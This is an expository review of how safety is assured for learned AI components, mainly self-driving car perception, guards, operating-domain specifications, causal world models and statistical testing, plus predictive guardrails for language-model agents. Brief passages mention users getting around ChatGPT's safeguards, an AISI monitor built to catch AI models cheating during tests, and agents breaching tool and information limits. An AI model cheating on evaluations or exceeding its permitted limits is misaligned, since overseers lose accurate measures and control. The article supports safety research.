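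A requirement can also set a permitted failure rate, and engineers can try to derive the detector's permitted rate from the car's. Suppose the car may brake too late for one pedestrian in ten million, and one detection in three frames is enough to trigger the brakes. If misses are independent, the detector may miss a pedestrian in 0.46% of frames, because 0.0046 cubed is about one in ten million. If misses always coincide, it may miss a pedestrian in only one frame in ten million. The same target for the car therefore leads to detector requirements that differ by a factor of more than 46,000.

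Any such rate also refers to some population of pedestrians and scenes. Wing makes this explicit by writing the verification problem as

D, M ⊨ P

The claim to be assessed is that AI model M has property P, given assumptions D about the data, including unseen data. P need not hold for every distribution of data. For example, a detector for city streets need not work under water. Someone therefore has to specify which distributions count, and Wing asks how to trust that specification. If developers base it on their training data, they repeat the assumptions that the assessment should check. Wing suggests checking it with separate statistical methods, or starting with a specification simple enough for people to inspect and then refining it.

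In specification mining, engineers infer properties from data or from a system's behaviour instead of writing them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes mining activation patterns, which record the units in a network that are active for images of a given class. The specification then covers inputs that produce the same pattern. These inputs can differ from the original images by far more than a small change in brightness.

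Mining finds properties that already hold, whether or not they should. If the training pictures show pedestrians only on pavements, a mining program may find that pedestrians occur on pavements, and the detector will satisfy that property perfectly. Mining is most useful when a person reads the result and objects to it. A list of activation patterns is harder to read than a sentence, so the reader has fewer opportunities to object.

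Developers can also place requirements on the training and test data. For example, they can require 5,000 pictures of people in dark clothing at night, and anyone can check this by counting. Of all the substitutes, this one is closest to how people express their intentions. However, meeting the requirement doesn't show that the network learned what the developers intended. It is also difficult to cover every combination of conditions, since ten conditions with five values each give almost ten million combinations. Wing lists how much data is enough for a given property as an open question. People also have to choose which conditions to list, and few would have included the colour of a car behind a traffic cone. Regulators have started to include data requirements in their rules.

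### Prohibited outcomes and assumptions about other road users

When nobody can specify correct behaviour, assessors can still list what must not happen. roboticlab.eu's *Open issues of validating AI components* calls this an anti-spec. For a car, the simplest version is "avoid accidents". No car can satisfy this unconditionally, because a pedestrian can always jump out at the last moment, so engineers have to decide which behaviour by other people the car must be prepared for.

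IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this question by defining, for a set of scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, such as limits on speed and acceleration. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or would rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable.

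The maximum speed that developers assume for pedestrians can determine whether a car's driving counts as safe. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18 metres to stop, and a pedestrian stands 2 metres from its path. If developers assume that pedestrians move at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian needs at least 1.33 seconds to reach the car's path, and in that time the car can cover 20 metres. If we ignore the car's length, it can therefore always either stop in time or get past first. If they assume a maximum of 2 metres per second, the pedestrian may need only one second, and the car can do neither if it is between 15 and 18 metres away when the pedestrian sets off. The car therefore has to slow down near the kerb only under the second assumption.

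Developers can estimate such limits from recordings of traffic, but they cannot learn from the recordings how rare a movement must be before they may ignore it. A runner can easily exceed 2 metres per second. IEEE SA, the IEEE's standards body, lists a 2025 amendment to the standard and a 2024 recommended practice for applying its assumptions. The IEEE working group notes that complying with such a practice does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. Other open problems, according to the roboticlab.eu article, are how to argue that the assumptions are complete, how to check a car against them, and how they relate to legal liability.

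The same article discusses Koopman and Widen's alternative, which is to hold an "AI driver" to the standard of a competent human. That standard would cover perception and social norms as well as movement. But courts have worked out what a reasonable driver is over many cases, without ever reducing it to a specification, and they could rely on people's understanding of other people.

IEEE 2846 mostly does not cover perception. Its assumptions limit how a pedestrian may move, and a car can only apply them to pedestrians it has detected. The person in the dark coat could walk slowly and predictably into the road, well within every limit, but the car would not brake if the network did not detect them.

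## Modelling the operating environment and guarding the learned component

The car hits the person in the dark coat because it brakes only when the network reports a pedestrian. A radar sensor with a conventional controller might have stopped the car, since it only has to detect something solid ahead. Engineers could then argue that the car is safe without explaining why the network fails on dark coats. One proposal for redefining assessment builds on this idea by adding a guard, a separate component that can block or override the network. Engineers then assess properties of the whole system, in this case the car, instead of trying to assure the learned component alone.

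### How much credit to give the network

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the three ways engineers can make a system dependable: build it without faults, stop faults from turning into failures, or limit and repair the damage after a failure. Critical systems have mainly relied on the absence of faults, typically with a target of less than one failure in a billion demands (occasions on which the system has to act). Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands neural networks well enough to supply the remaining evidence. They therefore expect faults in the network and design the rest of the system to tolerate them.

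Under the pure form of their dependability perspective, assessors give the network no credit, so the argument for the car's safety must hold however badly the network performs. Engineers have long treated commercial software of unknown quality in much the same way in critical systems. Under the pure trustworthiness perspective, assessors give the network full credit based on careful training, analysis and testing.

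Most designs fall somewhere between the two, and a short calculation shows why even a little credit matters. Let p be the proportion of demands on which the network makes a dangerous error, and q the probability that the guard contains any fault at all. The system can fail only if the network errs and the guard is faulty, so the probability of failure on a demand is at most

p × q

If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 10,000, the result is one in ten million. If engineers give the network no credit, p is 1 and the result rises to one in 10,000. They can multiply p by q without assuming that the network and guard fail independently, because whether the guard contains a fault does not depend on what happens on the road. This is why guards simple enough to be "possibly perfect", in Bloomfield and Rushby's phrase, are attractive. But a guard whose design overlooks one kind of pedestrian is faulty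 in this sense, so q can be small only if the guard has a very limited job.

A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, described the choice as "safe use of AI" or "safe AI". They observe that as AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to drift towards "safe AI" and try to make the network itself trustworthy. They consider aligning opaque networks intractable, and they want regulators to examine the deployed system and its application, not just the AI model.

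The advice to regulators is sound even if the claim of intractability is too strong. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks deserve credit in an assurance argument, and so does a measured error rate whose assumptions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept one argument for the trustworthiness perspective, that a guard often needs a learned component of its own.

### A car with three layers

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their approach with a self-driving car. Its primary system uses learned components to perceive the road and plan a route through traffic. The lowest level of the system is an automatic emergency brake of the kind that US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The brake's control laws come from the vehicle's dynamics. Engineers can assure the brake for a narrow set of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD, such as forward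 collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

A car with only these two layers brakes too often and too hard. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a box on the road. The primary system classifies the object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system has no category for boxes and registers only an obstruction. With the delay and dry-road deceleration from the earlier example, the car needs 66 metres to stop, so the emergency system brakes with full force at about that distance. If the box is empty, the braking was unnecessary, and the driver behind may run into the car.

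Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put a safety system between the two. It also uses learned components, but it builds a different and perhaps simpler picture of the road. It might register the box as an unclassified and possibly hazardous object and make the car change lanes as a precaution. If a lane change takes four seconds, the car covers 120 metres while making it, so the safety system has to act while the box is still well outside the emergency system's range.

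The middle layer, the safety system, only has to reduce how often the emergency system is needed, because the emergency system ensures safety within its micro-ODD. This layering is called defence in depth. A safety system with a different design from the primary system can reasonably be expected to fail somewhat independently of it, though Bloomfield and Rushby admit that engineers find it hard to demonstrate how much diversity helps in any particular case.

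It also constrains the layers that are working properly. The primary system may correctly calculate that it can pass close to a parked lorry, but if doing so would set off the emergency brake, it has to choose a worse manoeuvre. Designers therefore have to develop all the layers together, while keeping them different enough for the argument from diversity to hold.

The assured part covers only a few of the ways cars crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Stopping is not always safe either. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services.

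Designers could add an emergency system for each kind of collision, but the false alarms would add up. If each of five systems brakes without cause once in 10,000 hours, a car does so once in 2,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road does so once every two hours. A selector could switch off the systems that don't suit the current conditions. It would probably need machine learning to recognise those conditions, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough to be adequately assured from the trustworthiness perspective.

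They also report a more optimistic view of emergency systems. In the last second before a crash, a car can do only a few things, basically brake or swerve, so the guard may not need information about how the danger arose, though it still needs to detect that there is something to avoid.

### Why a guard depends on its picture of the road

A more capable guard simulates each planned manoeuvre in a model of the surroundings before the car carries it out, and blocks the manoeuvre if the simulation leads to a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby divide such a model into two parts. The domain model covers how things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times, and engineers can write it down and check it. The local model contains the objects currently around the car, with their positions and speeds.

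Suppose the guard takes its local model from the pedestrian detector, and the detector has missed the person in the dark coat. The guard simulates driving on at 15 metres per second, finds no object in the way and allows the car to continue. Its program contains no error, and a verifier could prove that it blocks every manoeuvre that leads to a collision in the model. The car still hits the pedestrian because the model does not include them.

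Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guards use no AI, either to perceive or to act. One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. The guard has all the information it needs, whatever the learned component does. Designers can sometimes change a product to make this possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that would have to recognise pedestrians in mixed traffic does not need to if it runs on its own track.

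The guard on a self-driving car in ordinary traffic is usually unassured, because it needs information about people and other vehicles that only learned perception can supply in enough detail. Giving the guard its own camera and network helps if that network misses different pedestrians from the car's main network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of learned environment models, warn that components that share data and internal representations can fail together.

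Errors in a learned environment model also tend to matter more than its average accuracy suggests. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. As Wang and colleagues point out, this favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the model is right about 99 routes but wrongly shows the hundredth as a clear short cut, the planner will take that one.

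For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making the local model easier to assure. Current perception systems work backwards, from an image to the objects that caused it. In predictive processing, which many scientists believe is how human perception works, the system uses its model to predict the next sensor readings and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, which they call a surprise, passes control to a slower process that reasons more carefully.

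This would help with a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van, because the model would keep predicting that the person will emerge on the other side. It would also continuously measure the model's accuracy. It might help less with the dark coat against the dark hedge, because the predicted hedge and the actual image would differ only slightly in a few pixels, which the system could easily treat as noise.

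### Stating and monitoring the operating conditions

Both the emergency brake and the network work only within an ODD, so an assessor needs to know exactly what it covers. An early version of an ODD might be a paragraph saying that the car drives in cities in good weather, and two engineers could disagree about whether that includes drizzle.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common structure for describing an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate. It sorts these into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, fog and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. Developers can then give each attribute a range and compare their ODD with someone else's. OpenODD, from the industry standards body ASAM, aims to make such descriptions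 machine-readable, so that a program can check whether a set of test scenarios covers the ODD or whether the car has left it.

A structured ODD makes the conditions precise but does not establish that the car is safe within them. Seshia and colleagues propose starting instead from the system and the property Φ, and using an algorithm to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee Φ. These assumptions should be as weak as possible, so that they exclude few situations, and the system should be able to monitor them at run time with its sensors. If an assumption fails, the system can slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

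These two aims conflict in the braking car. Write D for the distance at which the network reports a pedestrian. The weakest sufficient assumption is that D is greater than the stopping distance:

D > vt + v²/(2a)

The car can measure its speed, v, but not D for a pedestrian whom the network has not yet reported, and it can measure how much deceleration, a, the road allows only when it brakes. Engineers therefore have to replace this assumption with a stronger one about things the car can measure, such as rain on the windscreen. The stronger assumption will sometimes make the car slow down unnecessarily. It also requires somebody to justify a new claim, that the rain sensor's readings are a good guide to friction and visibility.

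### A causal model of driving in the rain

Rain affects the braking car in two ways. It makes the road slippery, which lengthens the stopping distance, and it obscures the camera's view, so the network reports pedestrians later. Speed also affects the stopping distance. The links form a small causal graph:

- rain → friction → stopping distance (d) → safety margin
- rain → visibility → detection distance (D) → safety margin
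- speed → stopping distance (d) → safety margin

The safety margin is D − d, the distance between the car and the pedestrian once the car has stopped. Suppose the network reports pedestrians at 40 metres in clear air and at 24 metres in rain or fog. Both figures exceed the original 20-metre requirement, which the engineers calculated for a dry road. The dry-road and wet-road decelerations from the first example correspond to friction coefficients of about 0.76 and 0.51.

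| Conditions | Speed (m/s) | Detection distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear air | 15 | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Dry road, fog | 15 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Wet road after the rain has stopped | 15 | 40 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Rain | 15 | 24 | 25.5 | −1.5 |
| Rain, reduced speed | 10 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

At this speed, the car can cope with poor visibility or a wet road, but not both. An ODD that set a separate limit for each condition would have to forbid at least one of them or permit the crash. Engineers can instead use the causal model to derive a limit on the combination, which allows the car to drive at up to 14.5 metres per second in rain.

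An engineer could infer the wrong rule from recordings of traffic. Suppose a fleet's cars drive at 15 metres per second on dry roads and slow to 10 when it rains. In the fleet's data, fast cars have a margin of 22 metres and slow cars 12. A statistical model that learned this pattern would correctly predict that the next fast car in the data will have the larger margin, but an engineer who concluded that cars should speed up in the rain would cause a crash.

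Judea Pearl's causal theory separates the two questions with an operator called do. To compute the effect of do(v = 15), one deletes whatever normally sets the speed, fixes v at 15 and leaves every other link unchanged. In rain, this gives a margin of −1.5 metres. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the same distinction for visibility. A predictive model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an assessor often needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

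The method is already used to analyse driving hazards. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) built a causal model of reduced friction, which they define as a coefficient of 0.4 or less. At 0.4, a car braking from 15 metres per second would need almost 32 metres to stop. They measure danger by how much braking or steering a situation requires. The model links friction to causes such as precipitation and temperature, and engineers can use it to find conditions worth excluding from the ODD. One resulting rule forbids driving when precipitation is at least 10 millimetres an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. The engineers then apply the do-operator to the rule itself to check that it reduces the danger.

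Koopmann and colleagues contrast this with a general rule, such as always keeping 5 metres from other road users. This rule might also reduce the average danger, but it would not stop a car from skidding on an empty icy road, and it would keep the car needlessly far from parked vehicles. Developers could not use it in a safety case to argue that they had dealt with ice.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) extends this approach beyond driving. It proposes models that combine causal links with probabilities and explicit constraints, in a form that people can read and machines can check. The models include the system's internal condition as well as its surroundings, so a dirty camera lens could appear in the same graph as the rain. Zou and colleagues want engineers to use one model to trace hazards, derive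 requirements, verify probabilistic guarantees and monitor the system in operation. According to the paper, engineers often use separate models for these activities today, and each may contain different assumptions about acceptable risk.

The paper's driving examples concern hazard analysis and deriving requirements, so they mainly show that the approach keeps the reasoning organised. In the example above, a reviewer could object to the 24-metre figure or to a particular arrow, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

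A missing arrow is harder to object to than one that is drawn. Koopmann and colleagues point out that it is also a claim that one thing does not directly affect another. The graph above has no arrow from rain to pedestrian behaviour, yet people run for shelter when it rains, and a runner may enter the road when the car is less than 24 metres away. More data on wet roads would make the friction value more precise without revealing this missing connection. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that better calibration of a model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. They conclude that any claim of safety depends on assumptions, which the system should monitor while it operates.

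### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the idea of a guard with an environment model to AI systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the AI system never acts on the world directly, because its outputs must first pass through these components.

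The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification for every input. Weaker guarantees include an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier uses more computing time. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification, and where possible it should include too much rather than too little.

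The proposal grades world models on a scale from 0 to 5:

- At level 0 there is no explicit world model, only whatever assumptions the training data contain.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as the image generator in the proofs about the taxiing aircraft.
- Level 2 is a learned program that generates causal models. People test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already written.
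- At level 3, human experts have audited the causal models completely.
- Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- At level 5, the guarantee holds in all possible worlds and no longer depends on a world model.

The graph for driving in the rain would be at level 3 if experts had checked it. Moving up the scale reduces how much an assessor has to take on trust, but it also limits what can be modelled. Pedestrian behaviour, for example, has not been derived from the laws of physics.

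The rationale for the programme is that testing misses too many problems. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridge building is a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

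Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They see them as an attempt to build AI without faults, which they say nobody understands how to do. This objection is partly mistaken. A verifier that checks each output before it takes effect requires an understanding of the world, but it does not require anyone to understand the network. In that respect, Guaranteed Safe AI resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's own guards.

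The objection is much stronger when it concerns the world model, because doubts about the model limit the value of the guarantee. The probability of harm satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate)

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. They can then justify a limit of about 1%, and proving that the first term is at most one in a billion would hardly change it.

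The proposal's main reply is that its definition promises safety only relative to a stated world model. Its supporters can also require an action to be acceptable in each of several competing models, which reduces the second term if the models leave out different things. They can add that testing also depends on assumptions, chiefly that the inputs in use will resemble those in the test, and that a written world model at least lets critics see its assumptions.

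These replies work well for a system with a limited set of actions and well-understood surroundings. For example, when a program switches power lines in an electricity grid, the effects follow physical laws that engineers have modelled for a century. The effects of an AI assistant that writes emails depend on the people who read them, so an expert would have little basis for putting the second term at 1%.

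The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. David Dalrymple, one of the proposal's lead authors, worked at ARIA. The original plan combined mathematical tools for writing world models and checking proofs, AI systems to help people use them, and demonstrations in particular industries. This order is sensible because an industrial demonstration would show how much effort a level 3 model of one real system takes to build.

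### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think that systems based on language models can be dependable without external checks. Some of the best checks apply to computer programs. In one that they describe, a verifier tries to prove that a program written by a language model is correct. If the proof fails, the verifier can sometimes return a counterexample, and the language model tries again. Such a guard has an exact domain model, because the rules of the programming language fix what each instruction does.

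Most of an agent's actions are not covered by such rules. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report on a company's customers, and the draft contains some of their names. To stop it, a guard has to predict that publication will expose private information. Developers have also begun to use language models for this task, asking one to predict the consequences of an action before the agent carries it out. They call this kind of guard a predictive guardrail.

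Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well this works by comparing three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the third, a gate obtained a prediction for each action it was set to check, blocked any actions it judged too risky, and sent them back for revision. Unless stated otherwise, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

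The agents worked on office-like tasks from the HarnessAudit benchmark and household tasks from IS-Bench. HarnessAudit scores how well an agent respects limits on tools, files and the flow of information, and separately how much of the task it completes. For IS-Bench, the table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Language model | Office safety: no prediction | Office safety: optional | Office safety: gate | Office completion: no prediction → gate | Safe household tasks: no prediction → gate |
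|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

In the office tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of them completed less of their work as a result. In the household tasks, only Gemini did better with the gate. The gate also multiplied the number of tokens used per task by 6.3 in the office and 3.2 in the household.

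Small differences in the household results mean little. Qwen's fall of 0.6 points is about one task in 160. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion in the household tasks was 27.5% when no predictions were available and 22.0% when they were optional, a difference of 5.5 points, even though it never requested one. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is well above that difference, but GLM's loss of 7.1 points is not much larger than it.

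To find out why the guardrails did not help more, Zhao and colleagues first checked the predictions. They gave seven language models recordings of earlier runs and asked which actions would turn out to be risky. Overall accuracy was often fairly high even when the models missed many of the risky cases. This can happen when risk is rare, because a model that labels every action safe is then usually right. Several models also caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

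The researchers then altered the predictions that Qwen received from its gate in the office tasks. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, the highest of any condition, and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that can hardly do anything has few opportunities to break a rule, so some of the apparent foresight in the gate's results may be the effect of interrupting the agent.

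In another condition, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the gate the actual result instead of a prediction. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Checking the true result of the next action was not enough, because violations still occurred later in the run. Ma and colleagues describe the same problem on the road, where a slightly aggressive merge causes no collision itself but sets off a chain of braking further back.

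Using a different language model as the predictor did not remove the trade-off between safety and task completion, so shared blind spots cannot fully explain it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI-based checkers that are both diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A developer could get diversity by buying a predictor from another company, but to demonstrate reliability, the developer would have to measure how many dangerous actions the predictor misses over complete tasks and how much harmless work it prevents.

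## What testing can establish without a model

A developer has to run a predictor and count the dangerous actions it misses to find out how many there are. This testing needs no behavioural model, so assessors rely on it heavily for learned components. How much it can establish depends on how rare failures must be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### Black boxes, white boxes and oracles

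In black-box testing, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also has a model of the system and uses it to choose the inputs. Suppose the braking car's controller follows a different rule when a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away. A white-box tester can see this threshold in the program and test at 19.9 and 20.1 metres, whereas a black-box tester would pick those distances only by luck.

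Testers can use a neural network's weights to search for adversarial examples. But they cannot tell from the weights of a large network how dark a coat has to be before the network misses the person wearing it. Sifakis's claim that testers can currently treat neural networks only as black boxes is therefore right in practice when they are choosing test scenes.

A safety property must hold in every run, so one bad run refutes it, but testers can prove it only by trying every input. They can do this for a circuit with 20 on-off inputs and no memory, which has only 1,048,576 input combinations. The reverse is true of claims that something can happen. Testers can prove that an AI model can break into a certain computer by recording one successful attack, but they can't rule it out with a hundred failed attempts.

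The oracle that judges each run can also make mistakes, and these matter more as failures become rarer. If a language model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and the oracle wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, the oracle will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating when it tested AI models. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating they had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

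Testers can sometimes find errors without knowing the correct output. In metamorphic testing, they compare two inputs that should get the same verdict, such as a street scene and a slightly darker copy of it. If the detector reports a pedestrian in only one of them, it must be wrong about one of them, and nobody had to label either image. This method cannot reveal the error if the detector misses a pedestrian in both.

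### How much failure-free testing is enough

Although testing cannot prove that a car never crashes, it can support a claim that crashes are rare. Suppose failures occur at random with an average of m kilometres between them. The chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is then

exp(−n/m)

Developers who want 95% confidence that the average is at least m have to drive far enough that a car with a worse average would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through:

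exp(−n/m) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ m × ln 20 ≈ 3m

Engineers call this the rule of three. For a target of no more than one collision in 3.85 million km, the test has to cover about 11.5 million km without a collision. The table also applies the rule to stricter targets and assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) for cars.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed | Time with 1,000 systems running non-stop |
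|---|---|---|
| One collision in 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 10 days |
| One death in a billion miles | 3 billion miles | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 340 years |

Testing a single system against the target of 10⁻⁸, the rate Sifakis cites for critical systems, would take about 34,000 years. The target of 10⁻⁹ comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that testing for this target would take 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. Their figure is a third of the one in the table because it corresponds to even odds. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of running another n hours without one is about 50%.

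At one death per billion miles, self-driving cars would be about ten times as safe as human drivers in the United States, but the public might demand more. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from self-driving cars would be a disaster in Germany, where traffic now kills about 3,200 people a year. They think self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

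The rule of three also creates a problem for the developer, because a car that meets the target can still fail the test. A car that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a crash. A car twice as good has a 22% chance, and one ten times as good has about a 75% chance.

Under the formula, allowing for one failure raises the requirement from 3m to about 4.7m, so the number of tests does not become astronomical if any of them fail, as Bloomfield and Rushby write that it does. But a failure usually reveals a fault. Once the developers have fixed it, they have a different car, and the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old one.

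### What the calculation assumes

The 11.5 million km have to be a random sample of the driving the car will do. Testing mostly on dry motorways gives little evidence about other conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby add that haphazard use does not produce a random sample. Testers need an accurate operational profile, a description of how often each situation will arise, and must draw their tests from it. Sifakis gives the example of a company that claims its car is safe after 10 billion simulated miles. That claim means little until someone also shows how the simulated miles relate to real ones, including their mix of roads, traffic and weather.

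Even a perfect sample gives only an average. *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), a University of York blog post by the safety engineer Simon Burton, describes a car that is more likely than it should be to hit road workers. Because most stretches of motorway have no road workers, this would hardly affect the overall statistics, but courts and the public would be unlikely to tolerate it. Suppose the car meets a worker close to its lane once every 100,000 km. If it drove 11.5 million km and passed all 115 workers without hitting anyone, the rule of three would show only that it hits fewer than about one in 38 of the workers it meets.

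The failure rate also has to stay constant. Software can fail after running for weeks because it has filled its memory, and short tests would not reveal that. AI agents that keep notes between tasks have a similar problem. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current. They point out that an agent with a memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry condition and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

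Burton writes that developers would need hundreds of millions or even billions of test kilometres to show that a car is as safe as an average driver, and would have to repeat the testing every time they adapt the system. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes trace which functions a changed line affects and keep the evidence for the others. Retraining a network may change all of its weights, which would leave no unaffected part whose evidence they could keep.

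Some evidence from testing the old version can still be useful. If the old version fails in a fraction f of situations and the new version's output differs from the old one's in a fraction d, then the new version fails in at most a fraction f + d. Developers can estimate d by running both versions on recorded images, which costs much less than driving. But to show that d is below one in a hundred million, they would need about 300 million independent images without a difference. Recordings also cannot show what happens after the new version steers the car somewhere else.

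### Sifakis's requirements for a test method

Random testing is too slow for critical systems, so testers try to choose inputs that reveal more. Sifakis proposes a framework that uses two functions to judge whether such a choice is sound. The efficiency function, eff(T), measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how thoroughly a test set T explores the behaviour relevant to property P. The score function, sc(T, R), measures how well the test set and the resulting runs, R, support P. For conventional software, eff might be the percentage of program lines that the tests execute, and sc the percentage of tests passed.

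Sifakis treats two test cases as equivalent if P gives them the same verdict. This allows a tester to try one case from each group of equivalent ones instead of all of them. The two functions then have to meet three requirements:

- Monotonicity: adding test cases never lowers the efficiency. If T₁ ⊆ T₂, then eff(T₁) ≤ eff(T₂).
- Consistency: equivalent test cases are equally efficient.
- Reproducibility: test sets with equal efficiency give similar scores. If eff(T₁) = eff(T₂), then sc(T₁, R₁) ≈ sc(T₂, R₂).

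A test is objective if other teams can reproduce its results. If two teams test the same detector equally thoroughly, and one reports 99% and the other 60%, the result depends on who chose the pictures.

Adversarial examples produce this situation. A tester could take 1,000 photographs in which the detector finds the pedestrian and change each one imperceptibly so that the detector misses the pedestrian. A human oracle cannot tell the two sets apart, so they should count as equally efficient, but the detector scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. However, the paired photographs are not equivalent under Sifakis's definition, because their verdicts differ. The argument works if "equivalent" means that the photographs have the same correct answer and look the same to the oracle.

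Sifakis thinks the requirement could be relaxed if researchers found statistical criteria that describe what causes adversarial examples. The requirement matters less for measuring an error rate in ordinary driving. If a tester draws photographs at random from real driving and almost none are adversarial, the measured rate is still valid for similar driving. But because adversarial examples exist, the tester can't test one picture and assume that the detector handles all similar ones, and the measured rate is useless if an attacker chooses the pictures.

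Ordinary code coverage does not meet all of Sifakis's conditions either, because another condition requires that combining equally efficient test sets produces equally efficient sets. Suppose four test sets each execute half of a program's lines. Combining two that execute the same half gives 50% coverage, while combining two that execute different halves gives 100%. The framework is therefore better read as a list of goals than as a description of existing practice.

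Sifakis uses the framework to compare six systems:

| System | Property | Basis for choosing tests | Oracle | Evidence, according to Sifakis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Mathematical model | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Mathematical model | Automated analysis | Conclusive |
| Human population | Response to a vaccine | Statistical sampling | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
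| Image classifier | Pictures get the right label, cat or dog | None established | People using clear criteria | Perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving cars | Formal rules, such as traffic rules | None established | Automated analysis | Perhaps statistical |
| ChatGPT | Answers suit the questions | None established | People using subjective criteria | None that is objective |

A model helps testers look in the right places, but the model may be wrong, so tests based on it are not conclusive, even for the solar system. Newton's theory of gravity had passed nearly two centuries of tests when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts.

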